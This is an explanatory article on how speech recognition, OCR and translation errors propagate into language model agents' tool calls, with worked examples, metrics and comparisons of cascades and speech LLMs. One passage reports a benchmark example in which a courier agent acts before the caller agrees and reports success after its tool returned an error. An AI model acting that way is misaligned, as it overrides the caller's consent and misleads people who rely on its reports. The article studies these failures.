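# Compounding errors in language model agents that perceive, translate and act

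## What is a perception, translation and action pipeline?

A perception, translation and action pipeline is a software system that converts speech, an image or a screen into text, translates that text into another language, and then acts on it, for instance by cancelling a booking or looking up a bank balance. The system acts through a language model agent, which is a large language model that can call software tools as well as write replies. Engineers usually build these pipelines as a cascade, a chain of separate models in which each model's output is the next one's input.

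Most of the pipeline is older than language model agents. Speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into a written transcript, and machine translation (MT) turns text in one language into text in another. Researchers were joining the two by the late 1980s, as Sperber and Paulik (2020) recount in *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, a survey of the field's first three decades. Agents added the final step, acting on the translated text. A person who reads a bad translation may notice that something is wrong, but an agent's tool call can change a record before anyone has read the text.

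### The stages and what passes between them

Elastic, a search software company, has published a working demo of the whole pipeline for a fictional bank. A caller asks a question in Hindi, Marathi or another Indian language. A speech recognizer transcribes the audio and detects the language, a translation model turns the transcript into English, and a short program sends the English text to an agent. The agent has three tools: one searches the bank's general help material, one fetches the caller's profile, and one lists recent transactions. The agent's answer is then translated back into the caller's language, and a speech synthesizer reads it aloud.

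A handoff is a point where one stage passes its output to the next, and intermediate text is text that one stage writes for a later stage to use. In the demo's sample message to the agent, the caller's input appears only as one English question, preceded by a name and customer number. The message includes neither the audio nor any score for how uncertain the transcript or translation was.

Sperber and Paulik call this ordinary design the loosely coupled cascade. Engineers build the recognizer and the translator separately, and the translator receives only the transcript that the recognizer ranks highest (the 1-best). It doesn't receive the other candidate transcripts or anything that a transcript cannot hold, such as intonation. Intonation can show whether "This is my niece, Lucy" introduces Lucy or addresses her, and the two meanings require different sentences in Japanese.

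The last handoff, the tool call, is narrower still, consisting only of the name of an operation and values for its arguments, such as a date or a customer number. Software can check that a value has the right type. In the bank demo, the surrounding program, rather than the model, also decides which customer number the tools use, so a caller cannot persuade the agent to use somebody else's account. Neither safeguard catches a value that is well formed and permitted but wrong.

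The input can also be text in a photograph, in which case optical character recognition (OCR) replaces the speech recognizer. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) tested translation models this way in *Hy-MT3*. An OCR engine read each image and passed only the extracted text to the models, which had to infer the original from context where characters were wrong or missing.

For an agent that operates a phone, the first stage can be a screen reader, a model that turns a screenshot into a list of buttons, labels and other elements. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (Xu and Wang, 2026) counts an element as misread when the reader misses it or gives the wrong text or state for it. On a simulated phone, the same agent completed 87.5% of tasks when given a true list of what was on the screen and 43.0% when given the reader's list. Xu and Wang chose a cheap reader partly so that there would be a gap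 to study, so the result doesn't indicate how large the drop would be with a better reader. It does show how much an agent's success can depend on a stage it doesn't control.

Many errors can also occur after the agent reads its input. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) sorts the failures of screen-operating agents by stage: misunderstanding what the screen shows, planning badly, overlooking an operation that appears only after another tap, and choosing the right button but tapping beside it.

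Speech LLMs, single models that take audio directly without a separate recognizer, now compete with the cascade. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide covers both and suggests the cascade for developers who want to inspect the intermediate text or replace one stage at a time. OpenAI's *Realtime and audio* documentation lists transcription, translation and voice-agent sessions as separate services, which a developer could chain together. LiveKit, which makes a framework for voice agents, recommends the cascade as the default for most agents in production.

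### Room twelve and room two

A caller to a hotel says "Cancele la habitación doce", Spanish for "cancel room twelve". In much of Latin America, "doce" and "dos" (two) differ only by a final unstressed vowel, and on a poor line the speech recognizer writes "dos". The translator translates this as "Cancel room two". The agent finds a stranger's booking for room two and cancels it, while the caller's booking for room twelve remains in place.

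| Stage | Input | Output | Right for that input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizer | Audio: "Cancele la habitación doce" | "Cancele la habitación dos" | No |
| Translator | "Cancele la habitación dos" | "Cancel room two" | Yes |
| Agent | "Cancel room two" | Call to the cancellation tool, room = 2 | Yes |
| Booking system | Cancellation, room = 2 | Booking for room two cancelled | Yes |

The translator correctly translated the word it received. It would have been at fault if it had received "dos" and produced "twelve". The agent had a clear instruction, a suitable tool and a room number that exists. An engineer who tested each stage against its own input would find only one mistake, a single wrong word. A rule that callers may cancel only their own bookings would have protected the stranger, but not a caller who had reserved both rooms.

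Later stages sometimes repair earlier errors. *Rethinking Multilingual Vision-Language Translation* (2025) reports that a translation model can correct some OCR mistakes, especially obvious insertions and malformed tokens. A model might correct "Habitación dxs" this way, but nothing in the text marks "Habitación dos" as an error, because it is good Spanish and names a real room.

*VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken factual questions in Telugu, contains a real case of the same kind. A speech recognizer replaced the word for ringworm with a similar-sounding, unrelated word. The language model correctly answered "fungus" when given the true text of the question, but "heat" when given the faulty transcript. Across the benchmark, switching from true text to recognized text made the answers to 11.9% of questions worse and 4.8% better. The remaining five-sixths came out about the same, even though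 this recognizer got roughly three words in ten wrong. Many recognition errors therefore do no harm, but it is hard to know which ones will.

Agents can also make errors that don't come from their input. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests the language model inside a voice cascade by giving it transcripts from simulated phone calls. Its opening example is a courier company's agent that receives a tracking number in which the speech recognizer got one digit wrong. The agent picks the right tool but passes it the wrong number. It also makes two errors of its own, acting before the caller has agreed to the new date and reporting success after the tool has returned an error.

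Their results support this. Six of the seven models earned between 82.3% and 88.7% of the available points for choosing the right operation, but only 64.9% to 78.1% for filling in the right argument values. Only 10 of the 490 scenarios deliberately garble the caller's words, so most of the wrong values must have been the models' own errors. A room number is an argument value, so the hotel's agent is most vulnerable where models are already weak on clean text. OpenAI's guide tells developers to test names and numbers, and to check that the system saved the correct appointment instead of relying on a confirmation that sounds right.

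### What "compounding" can mean

People who write about compounding errors use the word for at least three different things:

- Propagation: an error passes through later stages unchanged. "Dos" becomes "two", and "two" becomes room = 2.
- Amplification: an error causes further or larger errors. Having cancelled room two, the agent emails its guest a cancellation notice and gives the room to somebody else.
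- Multiplication: small, independent chances of failure build up because every step has to succeed. Twenty steps that each succeed 99% of the time all succeed only about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$).

An error can spread through a pipeline if one agent simply passes its output to the next without the evidence behind it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes chains of language model agents, such as a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, in which each agent gets only the previous agent's text, with no confidence scores, no record of where a claim came from and no access to the source documents. If the researcher puts a company's costs at $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion, the writer cannot tell that the number is wrong.

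Amplification happens because an early mistake changes the situation in which the agent makes its later decisions. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, argues that this makes further mistakes more likely. In the hotel example, every action after the cancellation starts from a booking system that is now wrong. The agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its actions and observations on the task, can then move further from what the caller wanted with each step, even if the recognizer makes no more errors.

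Multiplication involves no causal link between errors, and the arithmetic holds only if the steps fail independently, which they often don't. When Xu and Wang checked elements that their screen reader had misread in one run, it misread 73.2% of them again in another run, compared with the 30.9% expected if errors were independent at the same overall rate. An agent that uses that reader to look at the same button twice therefore gains much less than it would from an independent second reading.

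Errors can shrink along a chain too. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) split each agent's answer into separate factual claims, scored how poorly reference facts supported them, and divided the last agent's score by the first agent's. A ratio above 1 means the error score grew (amplification), and a ratio below 1 means it shrank (attenuation). In chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a ratio of 0.644. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the lower error score did not mean the answers were more accurate.

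*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why such differences are easy to miss. An agent that receives a false claim may reject, revise or adopt it, and different mixtures of these responses can produce the same final score. Yu, Lu and colleagues therefore ran each task twice, with and without a planted error, and compared what every agent received and wrote.

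The attenuation result probably does not apply to the hotel. Those chains dealt with general knowledge, where a model can check a claim against what it learned in training, and each agent could also see the original prompt. A model cannot learn from training which room this caller booked, and the hotel's agent never receives the original audio.

### Measuring mistakes and doubt

Word error rate (WER) is the standard measure of a recognizer. It counts the words that the recognizer substituted ($S$), deleted ($D$) and inserted ($I$), and divides by the number of words in the reference transcript ($N$):

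$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

WER treats all words alike, but an action may depend on just one of them. If a caller says "Cancele la habitación doce" and the recognizer writes "Cancele la habitación dos", one of four words is wrong, so the WER is 25% and the agent cancels the wrong booking. If the recognizer had instead dropped the article and written "Cancele habitación doce", the WER would also be 25%, but the agent would cancel the right booking. In a politer, twelve-word request, writing "dos" for "doce" would give a WER of only about 8%, with the same wrong cancellation. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) reports that an error in even a single Korean character can change which question the speaker seems to have asked.

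WER also requires a correct transcript to compare with, which nobody has during a live call. A running system can instead have a confidence score, a number that estimates how likely an output is to be right. Such a score can be judged by two quite different criteria.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of correct outputs. If a recognizer gives ten transcripts a confidence of 0.8 and eight of them are correct, it is calibrated on those ten. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write the condition as $\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$, where $Y = 1$ means that the output is correct and $c$ is the confidence. In other words, among all outputs with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct.

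The other is ranking, usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one. Suppose three correct transcripts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong transcript, the correct one scores higher in five (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

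A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling correct outputs from wrong ones. Lin and colleagues give the simplest case, a score that never changes. If a recognizer gets 80% of its transcripts right and gives every transcript a score of 0.8, it is perfectly calibrated. But every correct transcript ties with every wrong one, and since a tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.5.

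Suppose a different scorer gives the eight correct transcripts 0.7 and the two wrong ones 0.6. It is badly calibrated, because all the transcripts at 0.7 are right and all those at 0.6 are wrong, but its AUROC is 1. An engineer who uses it and holds back every transcript below 0.65 would catch both errors without delaying any correct transcripts. With the scorer that gives every transcript 0.8, any cutoff holds back all ten or none.

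## How do speech recognition errors become translation errors?

When the hotel's recognizer writes "dos", it has usually also scored "doce" as a candidate. A cascade discards "doce" before translation begins. Sperber and Paulik derive the cascade from an ideal system in a few steps, which show where the cascade loses this candidate and what else it loses.

### From every possible transcript to one

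Let $X$ be the audio, $S$ a possible transcript and $T$ a possible translation. The ideal system picks the translation $\hat{T}$ that is most probable given the audio. Many transcripts could fit the same audio, so that probability is a sum over all of them:

$$\hat{T} = \underset{T}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P(T \mid X) = \underset{T}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{S} P(T \mid S, X)\, P(S \mid X)$$

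Here $P(S \mid X)$ is the probability that the speaker said the words in $S$, and $P(T \mid S, X)$ is the probability of the translation given both those words and the way they sounded. The cascade first drops the audio from the translation term, and estimates the two terms with separately trained models:

$$\hat{T} \approx \underset{T}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{S} P_{\mathrm{MT}}(T \mid S)\, P_{\mathrm{ASR}}(S \mid X)$$

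There are far too many possible transcripts to compute even this sum. The cascade therefore keeps only the recognizer's best guess, $\hat{S}$, and translates it as if it were certain:

$$\hat{S} = \underset{S}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P_{\mathrm{ASR}}(S \mid X), \qquad \hat{T} \approx \underset{T}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P_{\mathrm{MT}}(T \mid \hat{S})$$

Suppose the hotel's recognizer assigns a probability of 0.40 to "Cancele la habitación dos", 0.35 to "Cancele la habitación doce" and 0.25 to "Cancele habitación doce", and the translator handles all three correctly. The last two transcripts both translate to "Cancel room twelve", so that translation has a total probability of 0.60, against 0.40 for "Cancel room two". But the cascade translates only the most probable transcript, so it outputs "Cancel room two".

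Sperber and Paulik call it an erroneous early decision when a recognizer passes a wrong transcript to the translator. *PiDA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Vietnamese. A recognizer wrote "ích" (useful) for the similar-sounding "ít" (little), so a translator turned "with little or no effect" into "usefully or without effect". These errors disappear when the transcript is right, so they should be more common in noisy audio. The usual remedies are to pass on more than one transcript, as an n-best list or a lattice, or to make the translator more tolerant of mistakes.

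A second problem is that the two models are trained separately, so the recognizer may produce unpunctuated text full of false starts while the translator learned from edited prose. *KIT's Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025* (Koneru, Züfle and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely case in translating scientific talks from English to German. Of the recognizers tested, Phi-4 had the lowest word error rate (WER), 9.71% against 11.49% for Whisper v3. Yet translations of Phi-4's transcripts scored 79.25 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, while translations of Whisper's scored 81.01. Whisper's transcripts also led to higher scores with a second translator. Koneru and colleagues suspect the cause is inconsistent punctuation and capitalization, which WER does not measure but a translator relies on.

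The third problem is information loss, which follows from dropping $X$ from the translation term. One of Sperber and Paulik's examples is the question "Will you have cheese or jam". If the speaker's pitch rises on both nouns, they are examples of what is on offer, and Japanese needs "dore" (which of several). If it falls on "jam", they are the only two choices, and Japanese needs "docchi" (which of two). The correct English transcript is the same in both cases, so even a recognizer with a WER of zero would not preserve the difference.

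### How much one recognition error costs

The classic measurement comes from *Assessing the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors on Machine Translation Quality* (Ruiz and Federico, 2014). Ruiz and Federico took the transcripts that eight English recognizers had produced for 580 utterances from TED talks and ran them all through the same English–French translator. It was a phrase-based system, a now obsolete kind that translates short runs of words and joins the results. They scored the output by translation edit rate (TER), the number of edits needed to turn a translation into an acceptable one, divided by its length, so a lower score is better.

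Some sentences are hard to translate even from a correct transcript. Ruiz and Federico therefore measured the difference in TER between translating the recognizer's transcript and translating the correct one. They fitted a regression with a separate baseline for each utterance and each recognizer, and found that each extra point of WER added about 0.63 points of TER. TER was 21.3% with correct transcripts, 27.8% with the best recognizer (9.2% WER) and 33.0% with the weakest (16.6% WER).

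The average damage grew steadily, with no sign that errors compounded within a sentence. If anything, their effects overlapped. If the effects simply added up, substituting 10% of a sentence's words and deleting 5% would worsen TER by about 10.9 points, but the fitted model gives 10.5.

The kind of word mattered more. Each point of substituted function words, such as articles and prepositions, added 0.72 points of TER, compared with 0.61 for substituted content words. Deleting a function word did less harm (0.55) than replacing it. Ruiz and Federico guess that the worst cases swap one part of speech for another, such as a preposition for an article.

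Five years later, *Assessing the Tolerance of Neural Machine Translation Systems Against Speech Recognition Errors* (Ruiz, Di Gangi and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural translator with a newer phrase-based one on the same eight recognizers and 1,124 utterances. The neural system was better throughout. On BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, it scored 47.9 on correct transcripts, against 43.4 for the phrase-based system, and 38.1 against 34.9 with the weakest recognizer. But recognition errors hurt the neural system slightly more. Its translation edit rate (TER) rose 0.61 points for each point of word error rate (WER), against 0.56 for the phrase-based system.

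Mistakes also spread further in neural translation than in phrase-based translation. When a neural translator computes each output word from the whole input sentence and the words it has already written, a local error can affect any part of the output. One recognizer turned "And he emailed me this picture" into "An emailed me this picture", and the neural translator produced "une photo m'a envoyé cette photo" ("a photo sent me this photo"). The misheard function words were at the start of the sentence, but the translator duplicated "photo", which belongs at the end. The phrase-based system also got the subject wrong, but it didn't duplicate "photo".

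In another utterance, the recognizer lost only the "-ed" of "stepped back". The neural translator then changed a phrase much later in the sentence, from standing at the "cold, hard center" of a storm to standing "in the cold and the center" of one. These are hand-picked examples from an early neural system, so they show that such errors can happen but not how often. They do suggest that an agent would have difficulty tracing a doubtful translation back to its source, because the damaged word in the translation need not be the one the recognizer got wrong.

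In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the regression for Vietnamese and English with two recognizers and a neural translator. The table shows how many points of TER each point of recognition error added in the three experiments.

| Recognition error | Phrase-based, English–French (2014) | Neural, English–French (2019) | Neural, Vietnamese–English (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted word | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.72 to 0.98 for similar-sounding words |
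| Deleted word | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.34 |
| Inserted word | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.28 |

Substitutions did the most harm in both English–French experiments, while deletions and insertions did the most harm in the Vietnamese one. The languages, recognizers and translators all differ, so it's hard to say why, and it would be unwise to apply any of these coefficients to a new pipeline. Among substitutions in the Vietnamese data, confused vowels did the most harm (coefficient 0.98), and words that sounded nothing like the original had no statistically significant effect.

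The Vietnamese experiment also shows that a better translator can lose more to recognition errors. Before any extra training, the translator scored 28.1 BLEU on correct transcripts, 23.7 on the stronger recognizer's output and 22.2 on the weaker one's. Further training on clean sentence pairs raised the score by 5.0 points on correct transcripts, but by 2.5 with the stronger recognizer and only 0.3 with the weaker.

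Training on deliberately damaged text recovers some of the lost translation quality. Nguyen and colleagues replaced words in the training sentences with similar-sounding ones and mixed the result with clean pairs. Compared with training on clean pairs alone, this added 2.0 BLEU with the stronger recognizer and 0.8 with the weaker, without hurting translation of correct text. Even with the stronger recognizer, translations of recognized transcripts still scored 5.4 BLEU below translations of correct ones. The retrained translator rendered the faulty "ích" sentence as "with little or no effect", because the rest of the sentence made "little" much more likely than "useful". The hotel's sentence has no such clue, so this kind of training would probably not correct its error.

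Using a more capable language model after the recognizer may not make up for recognition errors either. In tests with spoken Korean questions, *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* reports that these errors lowered different language models' performance by similar amounts, even though some models answered much better than others. Adding a disclaimer about the transcript to the prompt changed accuracy little, from 65.5% to 64.8% for one model, from 51.6% to 48.2% for another, and from 68.4% to 69.0% for a third. The paper identifies information lost at the recognition stage as the main bottleneck. The speech was synthetic and the task was question answering, but the result fits the derivation, since a later model cannot recover a candidate it never receives.

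### Why word error rate predicts the damage poorly

Averages over hundreds of utterances don't show how an error affects a single request. A wrong room number makes the agent act on the wrong room, as in the hotel example, while a lost negation reverses the request. Dropping the first word of "Um, please cancel room twelve" or "Don't cancel room twelve, please" gives a word error rate (WER) of 20%, but losing "um" is harmless, whereas losing "don't" makes the agent cancel a room the caller wanted to keep.

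Sentence length also affects how much recognition errors harm a translation. Ruiz and Federico give two utterances, each with a WER of 20%. The translation of the five-word utterance had a TER of 46.7%, while that of the twenty-five-word utterance had a TER of 28.4%.

Word error rate (WER) is an unreliable way to choose between transcripts of the same sentence. *When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025) translated a recognizer's top 20 candidate transcripts for each utterance and identified the translation with the highest BLEU score. That translation came from the transcript with the lowest WER in only 45.35% of cases. Koneru and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they used a language model to merge the output of several recognizers. On television recordings, the merged transcripts had a slightly higher WER than Whisper v3's (17.03% against 16.62%), but their translations were slightly better.

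The effect of WER also depends on the task. *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a Persian benchmark for models that take audio, compared each model's transcription error with its performance on the same item. Translation got steadily worse as transcription error rose, while multiple-choice reasoning barely changed. Filling in a tool call is probably more like translation, because the agent has to get names, dates and room numbers exactly right.

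Several newer measures try to weight errors by meaning. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026), which develops such a measure for text read from images, lists speech versions that charge more for names or sentiment words, or less when the wrong word has a similar meaning. Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Spoke What When?*, replace the word count with a comparison of whole utterances. A small neural network turns the correct utterance $R$ and the recognized one $H$ into vectors, and the error is

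$$\text{SemErr}(R, H) = \bigl(1 - \text{similarity}(R, H)\bigr) \times |R|$$

where $|R|$ is the number of words in $R$. Adding these errors up and dividing by the total number of reference words gives a semantic error rate. Their examples, from recordings of office meetings, show how far it can diverge from WER:

| Correct words | Recognized words | WER | Semantic error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is lovely | it is not | 0.33 | 0.67 |
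| yeah that is a mat | yeah that is a lot | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| that is a great idea chris | that is a great idea chris yeah yeah yeah | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| or maybe like a slogan | that could be like a slogan | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Comparing systems by semantic error rate instead of word error rate (WER) can reverse their ranking. On two-person interviews, one recognizer had a higher WER than another (16.3% against 15.3%) but a lower semantic error rate (7.5% against 8.1%), which suggests that more of its errors were harmless. Tawara and colleagues recommend using semantic error rate alongside WER.

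Their first example is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the recognizer dropped "lovely" as well as adding "not", and the missing adjective could account for much of the penalty. A single reversed word in an otherwise intact sentence is a harder test. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) warn about this case, for instance when a recognizer turns "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding".

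Ellis and colleagues asked two clinicians to compare 298 faulty transcripts of patients' speech with what the patients had said, and to judge whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. The clinicians agreed on 79% of the cases and settled the rest by discussion. None of the existing measures followed their judgments closely. Those based on neural models of meaning did best, WER was less consistent, and measures of shared word sequences did worst. A language model with an automatically tuned prompt did much better, matching the final labels in 90% of 50 held-out cases, though with so few cases its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%. The two clinicians' first judgments matched the final labels in 94% and 80% of cases.

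For a booking agent, the equivalent question would be whether the error changes the tool call. Like WER, all these measures need a correct transcript for comparison, so they can't detect a bad transcript during a conversation.

Translations are also harder to score when the source speech has no transcript, because metrics such as COMET use the source text as well as the translation. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (Cettolo, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) compared two substitutes for the missing transcript across 79 language pairs, an automatic transcript and a reference translation machine-translated back into the source language. The automatic transcript was more reliable as long as its WER stayed below 20%.

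### Finding the stage at fault

A poor score at the end of a cascade doesn't show which stage caused it. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that translate speech in one language into speech in another. One is a three-stage cascade that uses Whisper to recognize speech, the language model Gemma 3 to translate the text, and a synthesizer to produce speech. Its English translations scored 0.852 on COMET (here on a scale where 1 is about perfect) with FLEURS, a corpus of read sentences, but only 0.646 with another corpus, CVSS. A cascade that used a single model to go from speech to translated text scored 0.809 on CVSS.

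The low average reflects a severe failure in three of the eight languages, not a general weakness, although Koudounas and colleagues present the collapse as a sign that cascades are vulnerable to error propagation. In their breakdown by language, the translation stage kept repeating the same phrases on Spanish, French and Italian, and its scores fell to about 0.39. German scored 0.813. If the three failing languages averaged 0.39, the other five must have averaged about 0.80, close to the other cascade's overall score.

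Recognition errors might have set off the loops, but Koudounas and colleagues report no recognizer error rates for these recordings. The same cascade handled French and Italian well on FLEURS, so the languages alone don't explain the loops. The CVSS clips are about half as long as those in FLEURS, and the systems mostly used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word and is prone to repetition. Either might have contributed. Giving the translator correct transcripts of the same clips would settle whether recognition errors were the cause, since any loops that remained would have to come from something else.

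The speech synthesizer worked well. On CVSS, this cascade's speech was the most intelligible of the four main systems, at 96.6% word accuracy, so a listener would have heard the repeated phrases clearly.

In the other direction, from English, the cascade's weak point seemed instead to be its speech synthesizer. Its translated text scored highest of the four on a measure of character overlap. But when Koudounas and colleagues transcribed its spoken output and scored that, it came last, at 0.716 against 0.804 for the other cascade. Its word accuracy was also the lowest, at 65%. This problem would affect a caller listening to a spoken confirmation, but not an agent that acts on the text. The three-stage design can still perform well. In 40 clips of medical conversation between English and Chinese, listeners preferred this same cascade 70% of the time.

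*VākQA* measures the effect of translation separately from that of speech recognition. A language model given the correct Telugu text of each question earned an average answer score of 3.63. When a translator first put that text into English, the score fell to 2.74. Full cascades, which recognized speech and then translated it, scored between 2.44 and 2.80. Translation alone therefore accounts for most of the drop. *VākQA* interprets the results as errors compounding across stages, and the weaker cascades did lose a little more, but the best one did no worse than translation of the correct text.

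## Does removing the intermediate transcript solve the problem?

A direct model translates speech without writing a transcript first. Engineers train it on recordings paired with translations, so it directly estimates $P(T \mid X)$, the probability of a translation given the audio. In the hotel example, a direct model can keep both "dos" and "doce" as possibilities until it writes the English number, with any faint trace of the final vowel still available. The speaker's tone is also available, and it decides between "dore" and "docchi" in the Japanese question about cheese and jam.

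Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, expresses the advantage as an amount of information. With $Y$ for the right answer to some task, it is

$$\Delta I_Y = I(X;Y) - I(S;Y)$$

where $I(X;Y)$ measures how much the audio reduces uncertainty about the answer, and $I(S;Y)$ does the same for the transcript. A recognizer computes $S$ from $X$ alone, so the difference can't be negative. On paper, then, a cascade never has more to work with than a direct model.

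That is a strong argument, but it only concerns the information available, and a trained model may not use all of it. A direct model also has to decide eventually. If the phone line has erased the final vowel, the model must guess between "two" and "twelve", just as the recognizer did.

### Altered transcripts in 2019

The first practical obstacle was that direct models need recordings with translations, which are much scarcer than the transcribed speech and translated text a cascade needs. In *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation*, Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2019) compared the two designs on 162 hours of Spanish telephone conversation with English translations. The direct model beat the cascade by 35.3 BLEU to 32.5 when both were trained on all 139,000 sentences, but lost by 24.7 to 26.5 when they were trained on half. Extra transcripts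 and text translations did not fully make up for having fewer translated recordings. With 35,000 translated recordings and the full set of transcripts and text translations, the direct model still scored about 9 points below the cascade.

Sperber and colleagues therefore built models that write a transcript on the way but train as a single network. In the basic two-stage model, the second stage translates from the hidden states that the first stage computes while writing the transcript. In their attention-passing model, the second stage receives only a weighted summary of the stretch of audio that the first stage uses for each character. These summaries are meant to carry fewer of the first stage's errors, because a recognizer can write the wrong letter while using the right stretch of audio. Sperber and colleagues inspected 100 utterances and found that this was usually the case. A combined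 version passes on both the summaries and the hidden states.

An experiment tested how much each model depended on its transcript by replacing the transcript with the correct one or adding random errors at a rate of 10%. The table gives BLEU scores against four reference translations.

| Model | Correct transcript | Model's own transcript | Own transcript with added errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 58.2 | 32.5 | 25.7 |
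| Two-stage | 56.6 | 34.4 | 28.8 |
| Attention-passing | 40.7 | 35.3 | 32.0 |
| Combined | 58.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 |

Transcript errors still reduced the models' accuracy when all the parts were trained together. The combined version was the most accurate, but it lost 6.2 points when errors were added, nearly as many as the 6.8 the cascade lost. The attention-passing model lost about 3 points even though its translation stage never receives the transcript. This is probably because a changed character alters which audio the first stage uses next.

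The table omits the fully direct model because it has no transcript to alter, but its score can be compared with the first column. The direct model scored about 3 points higher than the cascade, whereas a perfect transcript raised the cascade's score by about 26. The direct model avoided the early decision but still lost most of the points the cascade lost, presumably because telephone Spanish was hard for these small networks to recognize in any form.

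### Speech LLMs against cascades

Speech LLMs get around the shortage of data by reusing existing models. A typical one connects an audio encoder, often taken from a recognizer such as Whisper, to a language model already trained on huge amounts of text. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert et al., December 2025) reported that five speech LLMs matched cascades only in selected settings. A later version added a sixth, Qwen3-Omni, and concluded that the most recent speech LLMs could match or beat cascades in various settings. Both versions found cascades the most reliable overall.

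The later version compares the six speech LLMs with four direct models and 12 cascades, which pair each of four recognizers with each of three language models. Every model has fewer than 32 billion parameters. The tests cover 13 language pairs, all into or out of English, and use 16 benchmarks covering nine conditions, such as accents, background noise and recordings of whole talks. Papi and colleagues score most of the tests with an automatic metric that estimates translation quality without a reference translation and gives the worst score to output in the wrong language. The table shows scores, where 100 is best, for one strong system of each kind: the direct model SeamlessM4T, a cascade of Whisper and the language model Aya Expanse, and the speech LLM Voxtral.

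| Speech | Direct | Cascade | Speech LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean read sentences, from English | 88.6 | 93.2 | 94.7 |
| Clean read sentences, into English | 88.3 | 92.6 | 91.8 |
| European Parliament debates, into English | 83.4 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Online videos, from English | 26.6 | 66.2 | 65.2 |
| Varied accents, from English | 90.1 | 86.6 | 87.8 |
| Mandarin conversation with English mixed in | 65.0 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
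| Read sentences that mix languages, into English | 85.5 | 90.2 | 91.9 |

The cascade and Voxtral score within two points of each other in every row. The choice of components makes a much larger difference. On the online videos, replacing Whisper with SeamlessM4T as the recognizer, while keeping Aya as the translator, cut the cascade's score from 66.2 to 36.6. Speech LLMs also vary a lot. On clean sentences, Voxtral scored 94.7, Qwen2-Audio 82.2 and Phi-4-Multimodal 71.0.

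Human ratings broadly agreed with the automatic scores. Five native speakers rated translations from a cascade, Voxtral and SeamlessM4T, with 60 items for each of eight language directions. The average ratings were 81.7 for the cascade, 80.4 for Voxtral and 78.3 for SeamlessM4T, but the cascade came first in only five of the eight directions. Voxtral left out part of the source more often than the cascade (10 marked omissions against 6), though these counts are too small to be reliable.

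Speech LLMs did best where speakers switched languages and where the audio was noisy. Cascades held up better on whole talks, where two of the speech LLMs, DeSTA2 and Qwen2-Audio, scored over 90% lower than on short segments. Voxtral, another speech LLM, did well on whole talks because it rejoins its pieces of encoded audio before passing them to the language model. Accuracy on names and technical terms seemed to depend mainly on the language model. Cascades that used Tower+, a language model specialized for translation, got the most names right, followed by Qwen3-Omni.

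The best evidence for avoiding an early transcript comes from Chinese dialects. The Whisper and Aya cascade scored 39% lower on regional dialects than on standard Mandarin, while Voxtral scored 18% lower. Both use Whisper's encoder, so the difference must arise after the encoder. One plausible cause is that the cascade has to transcribe speech into a standard written form. But the two systems also use different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the transcript.

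There was less evidence that access to tone helped. On emotional speech, cascades were more robust than every speech LLM except Qwen3-Omni. This is weaker evidence against access to tone than it seems, because the test mainly measures whether emotional delivery disrupts translation. The automatic score rates a translation against the source text, so it would probably not reward a model for using pitch to choose between "dore" and "docchi".

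Papi and colleagues cite the 2024 and 2025 campaigns of IWSLT, the main annual speech translation contest, where cascades also outperformed direct systems across several language pairs. The strong cascades in the 2025 campaign and in *Hearing to Translate*, unlike those of 2019, use a large language model to translate.

### A transcript inside the model

A speech LLM and a cascade usually differ in their language models as well as in how they handle audio. If Ultravox, a speech LLM that uses Llama 3.1, answers a question differently from a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5, the cause may be that Llama and Qwen reason differently. Billa controlled for this difference in three open speech LLMs by pairing Whisper with the language model that each one uses.

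The hypothesis was that on tasks where the words are enough, meaning $\Delta I_Y \approx 0$, a speech LLM and its matched cascade should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this, since two systems with the same information can still reach different conclusions. Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

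where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two systems agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

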